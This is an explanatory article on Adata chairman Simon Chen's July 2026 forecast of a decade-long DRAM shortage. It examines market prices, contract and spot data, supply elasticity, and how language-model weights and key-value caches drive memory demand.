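# Adata chairman Simon Chen's forecast of a ten-year DRAM shortage

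## What Chen said and the market he was speaking about

In July 2026 Simon Chen (Chen Li-bai), chairman of the Taiwanese company Adata, forecast that the worldwide shortage of DRAM would last another ten years. DRAM (dynamic random access memory) is the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. Adata is a module maker, which means it buys memory chips rather than manufacturing them, and sells them as memory sticks and storage drives. Chen attributed the shortage to artificial intelligence, because the data centres that run AI systems need very large amounts of memory. He also called talk of an AI bubble premature, meaning investment so far ahead of real demand that it has to end in a crash.

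Chen made the forecast to the Commercial Times (工商時報), a Taiwanese business daily. A Chinese summary, TMTPost's *威刚陈立白：未来十年最短缺的资源之一为存储，下半年价格仍看涨*, was circulating by the evening of Monday 20 July. The next morning, the Taiwanese technology magazine BusinessNext republished the newspaper's report as *AI泡沫2030後再談！威剛陳立白：未來十年最缺電力與記憶體* (2026), or roughly, "Let's talk about the AI bubble after 2030! Adata's Chen Li-bai: electricity and memory will be scarcest over the next ten years."

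Most English-speaking readers learned of the forecast second-hand, from hardware news sites. The fullest account is Tom's Hardware's *Adata chairman says DRAM shortage will last another 10 years*. HotHardware (2026) relied on Google Translate and reasonably warned that something might have been lost in translation. The accounts agree on the outline of what Chen said but disagree on some details, including the most newsworthy one.

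### TSMC's results and the fall in Taiwanese shares

A stock-market slump prompted Chen's remarks. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes processors to other companies' designs, including many of the chips that run AI, and investors treat its results as a gauge of AI spending. On Thursday 16 July, TSMC (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of NT$1,270.38 billion (US$40.20 billion), 36.0% more than a year earlier in Taiwanese dollars. Net income rose 77.4% to NT$706.56 billion, almost 12% above the analysts' forecast of NT$632.64 billion given in Financial News' *TSMC Reports Earnings, Sets New Record for Net Profit* (2026).

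TSMC expected revenue to rise again in the third quarter, to between $44.6 billion and $45.8 billion. But it expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, to slip from 67.7% to between 65% and 67%. It expected its operating margin, which also subtracts research and other running costs, to fall from 60.3% to between 56% and 58%.

American AI shares fell that same Thursday, and on Friday the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, lost 2,953.71 points, or 6.47%. It was the index's largest ever fall in points, exceeding the 2,065.87 points lost in April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs alarmed markets. A record in points is easier to set when the index is above 45,000. TSMC's shares lost 7.29% on Friday, and Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, fell by the exchange's daily limit.

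To explain why record profits set off a rout, Chang, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Taiex suffers biggest single-day point drop in history*, pointed to the lower margin forecast and the wider sell-off in AI shares. Adam Lin, an analyst at Moore Securities, instead said in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares extend losses but TSMC bounces back* (2026) that investors feared deleveraging (the forced or hurried sale of shares bought with borrowed money), above all in South Korea. He saw nothing wrong with TSMC's underlying business. TSMC had regained 1.31% by the Monday of Chen's remarks, though the index as a whole fell another 0.52%.

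Memory shares had been shaky for weeks. Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026) reports that in the first two days of July, Micron, the largest American memory maker, lost 15.5% and Sandisk, which makes flash storage, lost 23.3%. Sandisk was still up by roughly 3,700% over twelve months, so its sharp fall did not necessarily mean that customers had stopped buying chips. Neither explanation of the July rout involves customers cancelling memory orders. Investors doubted that the spending behind the orders could continue, and they still doubted it after Chen's reply. On 28 July the Taiex had its third-steepest fall in points, which Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers third steepest point drop amid AI spending concerns* (2026) linked to worries about AI spending. The fall came days after Google's parent company, Alphabet, had reported negative cash flow.

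### Memory chips, and who makes and resells them

A processor needs data and instructions, and memory holds them while it works (Fortune, 2026). DRAM stores them as electric charge in a grid of microscopic cells, where a charged cell stands for a one and an empty cell for a zero. The charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second, and the contents are lost when the power goes off.

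The research firm SemiAnalysis compares memory cells to buckets. For years engineers fitted more memory on a chip by making the buckets smaller. Each bucket is now as tall and thin as a drinking straw and holds so few electrons that sensors have difficulty distinguishing the signal from noise. Progress in packing cells more densely is therefore now very slow. Because each chip holds little more than last year's did, extra memory has to come mainly from making more chips, and eventually from building more factories.

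AI processors do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, so their designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside them. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips with a very wide connection to the processor. All other DRAM, such as the DDR5 chips in PCs and servers, is called conventional DRAM. The same companies make both from the same kind of silicon wafer, and factory lines used for HBM could otherwise make DDR5. A boom in AI data centres therefore reduces the supply of DDR5 and raises the price of home computers.

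NAND flash is a separate product, used for storage. It traps charge inside insulated cells, which hold the charge without power, but it is much slower than DRAM. A phone stores photographs in NAND flash and runs the app that displays them in DRAM.

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the DRAM market. China's CXMT is fourth and growing fast. Tom's Hardware cited reports that CXMT's output would approach Micron's during 2026. Nanya is far smaller. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also make NAND flash, as do Sandisk, Japan's Kioxia and China's YMTC.

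Module makers, one step further down the supply chain, solder bought-in chips onto circuit boards, test them and sell the result under their own brands. The Taipei Times (2026) accurately calls Adata a DRAM module supplier, while TechRadar's *Adata boss says DRAM shortage to last another decade* (2026) wrongly calls it a memory chip manufacturer. Adata has no chip factories, and Chen has no inside knowledge of when Samsung or Micron will open theirs. He does know how hard it is to buy chips and how eagerly customers take them. According to Han's *Historic memory shortages across DRAM, NAND, SSD, HDD, says Adata chairman*, an account of remarks Chen made in October 2025, the rivals for those chips are no longer other module makers but cloud providers, companies such as Amazon and Google that run large data centres and rent out computing. They order far more than any module maker can. Adata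 also holds a large stock of chips, which gains value whenever prices rise.

Reports of the memory boom often mix up contract, spot and shop prices. Memory makers and large buyers negotiate contract prices, usually for a month or a quarter at a time, so these prices move in steps. They are a better guide to what large customers are paying than spot prices, which buyers pay on the open market for immediate delivery. Spot prices change from day to day and react quickly to market sentiment. For shop prices, the website 3D Center, whose figures TechRadar used, found that DDR5 memory kits in Germany sold in July 2026 for 448% more than a year earlier, or nearly five and a half times as much.

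Alongside Chen's interview, Adata forecast that contract prices would rise by another 20% to 30% for DRAM and 35% to 40% for NAND flash in the third quarter. For the second quarter, Adata had reported increases of more than 40% in each, while the market research firm TrendForce put them at 58% to 63% for conventional DRAM and 70% to 75% for NAND flash, according to Borecraft's hardware blog post *Adata says DRAM and NAND are up 40% in Q2* (2026). On Adata's own lower figures, DRAM that cost $100 under contract in the first quarter would cost about $168 in the third. The same figures also imply that DRAM prices were rising more slowly than in the spring, even as Chen forecast a ten-year shortage.

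### Chen's argument

Chen gave an interview, not a paper, and nobody should expect a proof. Still, the accounts of it contain an argument, which comes to this:

1. Analysts underestimate how much computing, and so how much memory, AI will need.
2. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will expand cautiously.
3. Chinese memory makers cannot fill the gap, because they lack access to equipment and because factories take years to build.
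4. Even the factories due to open between 2028 and 2035 may not satisfy demand.
5. The spare computing capacity that Meta and others are renting out does not show that the industry has overbuilt.

From these Chen concluded that memory would stay short for another ten years.

Chen's forecast rests mainly on his claim about demand. He expects AI to spread from today's data centres into services for businesses, governments and consumers, and then into physical things such as robots, driverless vehicles, unmanned factories and shops, smart homes and low-orbit satellites. He says analysts who judge this demand from short-term capital spending (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and servers), or from how busy one company's machines are, have a "view of the sky through a pipe".

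The only figure that English-language accounts give for this demand is the number of devices, which Tom's Hardware reported could reach tens of billions. Chen's forecast depends heavily on the mix of devices, because a driverless car may need a great deal of memory and a smart light switch almost none. It also depends on timing, since robots that arrive in 2040 would not contribute to a shortage in 2032.

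Chen expects memory makers to expand cautiously because they have repeatedly expanded all at once, flooded the market and watched prices collapse. He thinks the big three have learned from this. Perhaps they have, but the high prices he predicts would reward whichever company expanded aggressively first. Tom's Hardware noted that SK hynix had just raised $26.5 billion from American investors to expand its HBM production, and that Nanya planned to quadruple its capital spending in 2027. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune that the AI memory boom looked like every earlier memory cycle, only bigger, and that it too would pass.

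Chinese makers, by contrast, would presumably expand faster if their access to chipmaking machines were not restricted. That limit does not depend on manufacturers choosing to hold back, though governments could loosen it and Chinese toolmakers could work around it.

It is not certain that the dates 2028 to 2035 came from Chen. TechSpot's *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027* (2026) attributes to him the statement that factories opening in those years may still fall short. *ADATA chairman warns memory shortage will continue for another 10 years* (Rocky, 2026), a Taiwanese retelling, uses the same years to summarise the companies' published building plans and does not attribute them to Chen. Other accounts report a broader and blunter claim, which can safely be ascribed to him, that neither the big three nor the Chinese makers can meet the combined demand within a decade. A journalist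 may have added the dates, but they are useful because they give readers something to check.

Reports that Meta, and in some versions Elon Musk's company xAI, had begun leasing out computing capacity looked to many investors like an admission that the companies had bought too much. Chen replied that one company's idle machines reveal little about total demand. He has a point, since whoever leases the machines evidently wants them. But his reply only answers an objection. Even if a company has built the right amount of computing capacity for the world, there can still be enough memory, so the fifth premise could be correct without prolonging the shortage.

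Chen also claimed that electricity, especially green electricity, and memory would be the world's two scarcest resources over the next decade. Rocky explains the pairing by saying that a processor sits idle without memory to feed it, and a data centre cannot start without power. The accounts of the interview don't mention that the two shortages can work against each other. A data centre that cannot get a power connection does not yet need memory, so a severe enough electricity shortage would ease the memory shortage.

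It is also unclear whether Chen's forecast covers all memory or only DRAM. The Chinese headline at BusinessNext uses 記憶體, the general word for memory, and a second version on the same page refers to ten more years of memory shortages even with new factories. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot reported it as a forecast about DRAM. The narrower reading is easier to defend, because TrendForce expects NAND flash supply to exceed demand in the second half of 2027.

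### What Chen said about the bubble

Chen's most widely repeated remark was about when an AI bubble might occur. In HotHardware's machine translation, he said that after 2030, "let's discuss whether the AI bubble will occur in 2040 or 2050". Tom's Hardware has almost the same wording, and both versions fit the Chinese headline. So the discussion may begin after 2030, and the bubble itself might come in 2040 or 2050.

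News coverage soon changed what Chen had said about a bubble. Tom's Hardware quoted him correctly in its article, but its headline said that he dismissed bubble talk until "2040 or 2050". TechSpot also reported him as suggesting that nobody should discuss the subject seriously before 2040 or 2050, which delays the discussion by a decade or two. TechRadar erred in the other direction, with a headline saying that the bubble would not burst before 2030. *威刚警告称：DRAM供应短缺或持续十年* (吕, 2026), on the Chinese games site 3DMGame, strayed furthest from the quotation, saying that the industry will keep needing more DRAM, NAND flash and computing power until 2040 or 2050.

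Of these versions, TechRadar's is the easiest to take literally. If Chen thinks a bubble is not worth discussing until after 2030, he presumably does not expect one to burst before then, though he never quite says so. This version also fits what he had said a month earlier, when DIGITIMES's *威剛跨海外資料中心建置新動能 陳立白：AI含金量提高1Q27迎收割* (2026) reported that he expected AI data centre construction to keep growing strongly for at least four or five years, until about 2030 or 2031. "2040 or 2050" sounds more like a way of dismissing the question, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast of a crash in either year or of a memory shortage lasting until then. He forecast a memory shortage of ten years, which from July 2026 would last until the middle of 2036.

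## What a ten-year shortage would mean

The published accounts of Chen's interview do not define a shortage, and without a definition nobody could judge in 2036 whether he was right. The usual economic definition works well enough for DRAM: a shortage exists when buyers want more DRAM at the going contract price than memory makers supply.

The going price is essential to this definition. If prices moved freely from minute to minute, a shortage would end almost as soon as it began, because the price would rise until enough buyers gave up and everyone still willing to pay could get their chips. But DRAM contract prices hold until the next round of talks, and some of the largest buyers have negotiated price ceilings that last for years. So the contract price can stay too low to balance demand with supply, and some orders go unfilled.

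Analysts have to estimate the gap between supply and demand from unfilled orders, memory makers' stocks and what customers say they need, because sales figures count only the demand that was met. TrendForce expresses its estimate as a "sufficiency ratio", which is negative when supply falls short. In the week of Chen's interview, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecast that the ratio would become more negative in 2027.

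### High prices, rationing and slower price rises

DRAM can be very expensive without being short. In November 2026, 서 (2026) reported in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*, sellers on the spot market were cutting prices to clear their stock while buyers waited for further cuts. Prices were still extraordinarily high, but a seller who cannot sell existing stock is not facing a shortage. The supply of phone memory had also loosened by then. According to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*, buyers of mobile DRAM held 12 to 14 weeks of stock in the third quarter, and price talks had reached a stalemate.

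Rationing is better evidence of a shortage. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) describes memory makers early in 2026 dividing limited output among their customers according to what they judged each one really needed. Even leading PC makers with guaranteed allocations saw their stocks shrink. But a memory maker can also ration one group of customers to serve another. *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, includes a forecast that South Korean makers will produce at least 20% less PC DRAM in 2027 because they are giving priority to servers. Laptop makers would certainly feel that as a shortage, but it could happen even while the world's total DRAM output was growing.

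Rationing also makes demand harder to measure, because a buyer who expects to receive half of any order has a reason to order twice what it needs. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that PC makers were still buying aggressively in October because they expected supply to be tight in 2027. Some of the demand in a shortage therefore comes from fear of the shortage, and that part can disappear quickly.

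Slower price rises are the most confusing of these signs. In July TrendForce forecast in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) that price increases would shrink, yet it expected the market to remain "extremely tight". It had two main reasons for expecting smaller increases, and they point in opposite directions:

- Long-term agreements limit what memory makers can charge some cloud providers. By the fourth quarter, price ceilings applied to nearly half of the volume that customers were buying, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A ceiling slows price rises without ending the shortage. It may even prolong it, since a buyer with a protected price has less reason to economise on memory.
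- PC and phone makers were close to the most they could afford. When they buy less, demand falls and the shortage really does shrink.

A smaller price rise is weak evidence that the shortage is easing unless we know which buyers caused it. TrendForce expects DRAM to remain short throughout 2027, even as contract prices level off in the second half of that year.

### Three readings of Chen's forecast

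Chen's ten-year shortage could mean any of these:

1. Supply falls short of demand in every year until the middle of 2036.
2. Prices stay above their 2025 level until then.
3. The market is short on average, with some dips along the way.

The every-year reading, in which the shortage lasts through all ten years, is closest to Chen's claim that memory makers could not meet the combined demand within a decade. It is also the easiest to refute, because one year of surplus would be enough. The clearest sign of a surplus would be contract prices falling for several quarters in a row while memory makers' unsold stocks grew, since sellers with unfilled orders have no reason to cut prices. One month of falling spot prices would not count, nor would a surplus of phone memory while server builders were still short. Pritchard (2026) reported in *RAM Prices in 2027* that TrendForce expects contract prices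 to fall in 2028. If they do, and the fall lasts, this reading will have been refuted about eight years before the decade ends.

The claim that prices will stay above their 2025 level is a weak one. On TrendForce's figures, contract prices at the end of 2026 are roughly five and a half to six and a half times what they were in the third quarter of 2025. They could crash by 80% and still be above that level, so Chen's forecast would still be correct on this reading. Lastingly higher prices would not prove a shortage either, since memory makers might fill every order at twice the 2025 price. The claim would be refuted if the contract price per gigabit returned to its 2025 level and stayed there for a couple of quarters. The baseline matters because prices rose during 2025. The third quarter is a reasonable choice because it was the last one before the steepest rises.

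If the forecast means only that the market will be short on average, it can't be refuted until someone specifies how many periods of surplus are too many. One possible rule is that the market must be short in more than half of the forty quarters from July 2026 to June 2036, so twenty quarters of surplus would refute the forecast. Under that rule, even if a glut began in January 2027 and continued without a break, Chen would not be wrong until the end of 2031. A forecast that takes so long to refute is of little use to someone deciding whether to build a factory or when to buy a computer.

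Unless Chen says otherwise, it seems fairest to judge his forecast by the every-year reading, because that is what his words mean and because it is the only one of the three readings that would be surprising if it came true.

### Why a small gap moves prices a lot

DRAM prices can multiply when supply is only slightly too low, because the largest buyers barely reduce their orders when prices rise. A server is useless without memory, so a cloud provider that has already paid for processors and a building will not leave them idle to save money on memory. TrendForce reported in *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) that cloud providers' willingness to pay more also pushed other customers to accept higher prices to keep their allocations.

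Economists measure this responsiveness with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in the quantity that buyers want when the price rises by 1%. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the elasticity for DRAM is −0.1, so that a 1% price rise reduces demand by about 0.1%. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, then

quantity demanded = starting quantity × (new price ÷ old price)^−0.1

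If supply falls 5% short, prices have to rise until buyers want only 95% of what they wanted before. The ratio of the new price to the old, raised to the power −0.1, must therefore equal 0.95. That makes the ratio 0.95^−10, or about 1.67, which is a price rise of about 67%.

Memory booms end badly because even a small surplus can turn record profits into losses. With the same elasticity, a 5% surplus would cut the price by 39%.

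The illustration is plausible. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4%. Memory makers were thus earning about 4.5 times as much for the same quantity of memory. If the elasticity were −0.1, demand at the old prices would have had to grow by only 21% to produce that result. The true elasticity is unknown, but a huge price rise does not prove that there is a huge gap between supply and demand.

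The buyers who drop out of the market are mostly those who can least afford higher prices. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments will fall 16.7% in 2026, while the average price of a phone rises 27.6%. In effect, some people will go without new phones, which frees memory for data centres.

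### Why a gap cannot simply persist for ten years

Demand growing a little faster than supply every year does not work as a description of a shortage over the full ten years.

Suppose the market starts in balance, demand at constant prices grows 25% a year, and supply grows 20% a year. After one year, demand is about 4% above supply. After ten years, demand is 9.3 times its starting level (1.25^10) and supply is only 6.2 times (1.20^10). Supply then meets about two-thirds of demand, so prices have to rise until buyers forgo the remaining third.

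How high would prices have to go? The answer depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Price elasticity of demand | Price rise that clears a 5% shortfall | Price after ten years, as a multiple of the starting price |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 67% | 59 |
| −0.2 | 29% | 7.7 |
| −0.5 | 11% | 2.3 |
| −1 | 5% | 1.5 |

At −0.1, prices would rise by 50% every year, and memory that cost $100 would cost about $5,900 after ten years. This is implausible because long before then, engineers would rewrite software to use less memory, cloud providers would cancel projects that were no longer profitable, and memory makers would build every factory they could. Buyers who have little choice but to pay this quarter have many more options over five years, so the lower rows of the table are more useful for a ten-year forecast.

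But in those lower rows, higher prices close the gap. At an elasticity of −0.5, prices a little more than double, demand falls by a third from its hypothetical level, and everyone willing to pay the new price can buy memory. This would not be a shortage by the definition above, even though DRAM would be expensive.

Orders can go unfilled for a decade only if something keeps prices from catching up with demand. Price ceilings could do that for a while. According to 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, SK hynix says the volumes it has contracted or is negotiating cover practically all of its DRAM and HBM output until 2029. About seven years of Chen's forecast would remain after that.

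The alternative is that demand repeatedly outruns expectations. Each time prices and factories caught up, memory makers would have to face a new use for memory that they had not planned for. Chen's account of AI spreading from data centres to robots and driverless vehicles could be read this way, so his forecast is at least coherent. But if enough memory makers believed it and started building factories for that demand now, the shortage would end early.

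### The price record to the end of 2026

TrendForce publishes quarterly price forecasts for conventional DRAM before or during the quarter and often revises them. It publishes a settled figure, if at all, a couple of months after the quarter ends. News stories often quote the forecasts as though buyers had already paid those prices. The second-quarter rise that Borecraft compared with Adata's figure was a forecast.

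| Quarter | TrendForce's forecast of the rise | Settled rise | Price, if the third quarter of 2025 = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23% | 45–50% | $145–150 |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, then 90–95% | 93–98% | $280–297 |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | $442–484 |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | – | $500–571 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – | $550–657 |

The last column compounds settled price rises where they exist and forecast rises elsewhere. TrendForce's latest forecasts for the four quarters of 2026 alone compound to a price 3.7 to 4.3 times that of late 2025.

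Forecasts of DRAM price increases for late 2025 were far too low. At the end of October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the expected fourth-quarter increase to between 18% and 23%. TrendForce later put the actual increase at 45% to 50%. Specialists missed by that much with only two months of the quarter left, so forecasts for 2036, whether Chen's or more pessimistic ones, deserve little trust.

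Revenue for the second quarter of 2026 provides a rough check on the price forecast. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* attributes the increase to sharply higher contract prices and reports only modest growth in shipments, which is consistent with a price rise close to the forecast.

The third-quarter figures are less clear. In October TrendForce still estimated that prices had risen 13% to 18% for conventional DRAM, and 8% to 13% for all DRAM including HBM. Revenue rose 24.5%, to $192.6 billion. If the estimate for all DRAM was right, shipments must have grown 10% to 15% in three months, though TrendForce had expected modest growth. Memory makers may have shipped more than it expected, or prices may have risen faster, closer to Adata's 20% to 30%. Chen said memory makers had given customers that range, according to press reports cited in TrendForce's *Memory Rally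 Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026).

东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial site, cites even higher press estimates, with rises of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. Combined with the two settled rises, these would put the third-quarter price of conventional DRAM at more than seven times its level a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figures, which imply an average of about 4.5 times. HBM contract prices fell in 2026, which lowers the average, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

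Shop prices support the lower estimates. Burke and colleagues found that 32GB DDR5 kits cost 363% more in September 2026 than a year earlier, or about 4.6 times as much. The price of 64GB kits rose from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400, at least 5.4 times as much. TrendForce's contract figures compound to between 5.0 and 5.7 times the starting price over almost the same period. Kit prices should rise somewhat less than the prices of the chips inside them, since the circuit board and the shop's other costs have not risen fivefold.

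Shop prices kept rising in November. Pritchard put the average American price of a 32GB kit at about $675. In *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少*, 佐藤 (2026) found only one 32GB kit left for under ¥60,000 in Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district, and a 128GB kit at ¥550,000.

Another set of contract prices shows a smaller increase. In October, large buyers paid about $52 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a record for the tenth month in a row, according to 科创板日报's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). The Chinese newspaper says this is more than double the price at the end of 2025, while TrendForce's figures suggest roughly a fourfold rise. "More than double" is only a minimum, and a price from late December would already include increases that a fourth-quarter average partly misses. The two sources may also track different mixes of products. The compounded figures in the table are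 a guide to the market as a whole, not to the price of any particular chip.

By the end of 2026 contract prices were still setting records, but by small amounts. A basic 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose 5.77% in October to $27.50, its nineteenth monthly increase in a row, according to *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026). The same chip had cost $2.90 in June 2016, when the data begin. *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (财联社, 2026) reported that it rose only 1.8% in November, to $28. Some buyers resisted when memory makers asked for 15% to 20% more in the fourth-quarter talks, and by early December some companies, including Chinese ones, were postponing purchases because DRAM was too expensive, according to *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (이데일리, 2026).

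Even so, the market as a whole still looks short. Kim Dong-won, head of research at KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage, puts memory inventories at a record low of under ten days. Spot prices have slipped but remain above contract prices. On 27 November the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip sold for $42.71 on the spot market, about 50% more than under contract. The 16-gigabit DDR5 chip sold for $60.33, about 16% more than October's contract price. Few buyers would pay the spot price if they could get all they wanted under contract. The DDR4 premium may exaggerate the shortage, because memory makers are retiring that older generation and few of its chips are traded. The DDR5 premium is a better indicator. If it disappears, large buyers will have little reason to accept another price increase in their next contract negotiations.

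## Whether AI will keep raising demand for memory

Chen's first premise is that analysts underestimate how much computing, and therefore memory, AI will need. They did underestimate how much buyers would spend on memory. In May 2026, *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026), from TrendForce's memory-market service DRAMeXchange, raised the company's forecast of that year's worldwide memory sales from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion. But sales reflect price as well as quantity, and Chen's argument requires the quantity to keep growing for ten years, which depends on how AI systems use memory.

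### Weights, conversations and agents

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and a processor needs them in memory before it can produce any text. In the common 16-bit format each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives this figure for Meta's Llama-3-70B, which is more than the 80 GB of HBM on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. All users of the same copy of the model share its weights, so this part of the memory does not grow with each new user.

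Each conversation also needs memory of its own. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it chooses each new token by looking back at all the earlier ones. For every earlier token, each layer of the model computes a "key", which helps it judge whether that token is relevant, and a "value", which carries the token's information. Recomputing all of these for every new word would be very wasteful, so the system stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. The cache grows by a fixed amount with every token:

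bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value, and the heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, so each token takes 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, therefore takes 42 GB.

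All this memory has to be fast because the processor rereads the weights and the conversation's whole cache for every token it writes. By Singh's figures, an H100 could do about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a single conversation requires only about one operation per byte. Companies therefore serve many conversations together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Each conversation still needs its own cache, so keeping an expensive processor busy means filling its memory with caches.

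AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running software and reading the results, need more of both kinds of memory. Each step adds text to the cache. TrendForce reported in May that heavy users were consuming up to four times as many tokens as before. The software runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) with conventional DRAM. AI servers traditionally had one CPU for every eight AI processors. Newer designs have one for every four, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two. Evertiq reported that by October cloud providers were also buying more memory for general servers that run agents.

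It is hard to say how much memory those general servers will need. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes training a model with millions of sandboxes running at once. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run software without damaging anything outside it. DeepSeek fitted more than 2,500 sandboxes on each machine, up from about 1,000, partly by allocating them more memory in total than the machine had. At that density, a million sandboxes would need about 400 machines, which is not many for a large cloud provider. A customer's agent working on a big program could need far more memory than a training exercise does, so the number of agents alone is a poor guide to demand for DRAM.

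### The memory needed for 100 conversations

Suppose one copy of a model serves 100 conversations at once, each 128,000 tokens long, with no text shared between them. The table compares Llama-3-70B, from 2024, with two models from 2026. The cache figure for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B comes from *Minima-KV* (2026), a paper on cache compression. The table assumes two bytes per weight for Llama and Qwen and one byte for DeepSeek. It leaves out working space and some small stores that do not grow with the conversation.

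| Model | Weights | Cache per token | Cache for 100 conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 140 GB | 327,680 bytes | 4,194 GB | 4,334 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 65,536 bytes | 839 GB | 893 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 GB | 890 bytes | 11 GB | 759 GB |

Counting only memory capacity, the Llama model would need 55 H100s and the DeepSeek model 10, even though the DeepSeek model has more than ten times as many weights. The gap widens with more conversations. At 1,000, the Llama model would need about 42,000 GB of memory and the DeepSeek model only 862 GB.

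With the older design, memory needs grow almost in proportion to use, even for small models. *MosaicKV* (2026) calculates that the caches for eight long conversations with Llama-3.1-8B need eight times as much memory as the model's weights. With the DeepSeek design, memory needs hardly depend on use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish cache sizes for their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table those models resemble.

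### Whether software savings will reduce demand

DeepSeek has cut its cache per token 437-fold since its first model, in less than three years. If other companies did the same, Chen's forecast would be doubtful.

Some of the savings can happen only once. Singh writes that early systems wasted 60% to 80% of the memory set aside for caches by reserving space for text they never processed. Allocating the space in small blocks cut the waste to under 4%. Storing numbers less precisely also has a limit, because quality falls faster below four bits per number, at least with simple methods. Another technique moves caches out of HBM into ordinary server memory or solid-state drives, which saves HBM but uses more of the other two.

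The usual reply is that people use more of a thing when it becomes cheaper, and there is some evidence of this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous generation, credits its smaller cache with making million-token conversations routine. But those are only about eight times as long as a 128,000-token Llama conversation, while DeepSeek's newest cache takes 368 times less space per token than Llama's. A million-token conversation with the new model occupies 0.89 GB, so a company would have to run 47 at once to fill the 42 GB that the one Llama conversation needed. Longer conversations cannot make up the difference, so the extra demand would have to come from many more conversations and agents.

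A better reply is that HBM comes attached to processors, so a company that needs ten times as many processors for their arithmetic will buy ten times as much HBM, whether or not the caches fill it. Chip designers could fit less HBM to each processor, but only in new chips, and a faster processor may still need the memory's speed. The record so far also supports Chen. By Singh's figures, DeepSeek's 2024 model V2 already used about a fifth as much cache per token as Llama-3-70B, and the shortage came anyway. This doesn't settle the ten-year forecast, because software engineers can make several more rounds of savings before a factory planned today has paid for itself.

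### What the cloud providers' budgets imply

In August TrendForce estimated that the major cloud providers' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), DRAM and NAND flash together would take 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. With 2025 spending set to 1, this gives:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | 1.98 | 2.97 |
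| Memory | 0.93 | 2.02 |
| Everything else | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Spending on memory would rise 117% in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings, power equipment and networks, would fall by about 9%. The increase in memory spending would be larger than the increase in the total budget.

In dollars, this is a stretch. DRAMeXchange put the nine largest cloud providers' spending in 2027 at about $1.3 trillion. If the percentages apply to those nine, they would spend about $410 billion on memory in 2026 and $880 billion in 2027, and their share of TrendForce's forecast for worldwide memory sales would rise from 46% to 69%. Gartner (2026) forecasts memory sales of $837 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Unless its 2027 total is well over $1 trillion, the nine would need an even larger share that year. TrendForce's May forecast for the market may be out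 of date, since its previous one soon was.

The fall in other spending is harder to believe. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM, measured in bits, to grow 27% in 2027. That memory has to go into servers, and the providers would have 9% less to spend on the rest of those servers. They could manage if each server held much more memory, or if processors became cheaper. But DRAMeXchange's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), the full version of the August release, predicts the opposite in both cases, because costly memory gives Nvidia a reason to raise its prices and cloud providers a reason to put less memory in each system.

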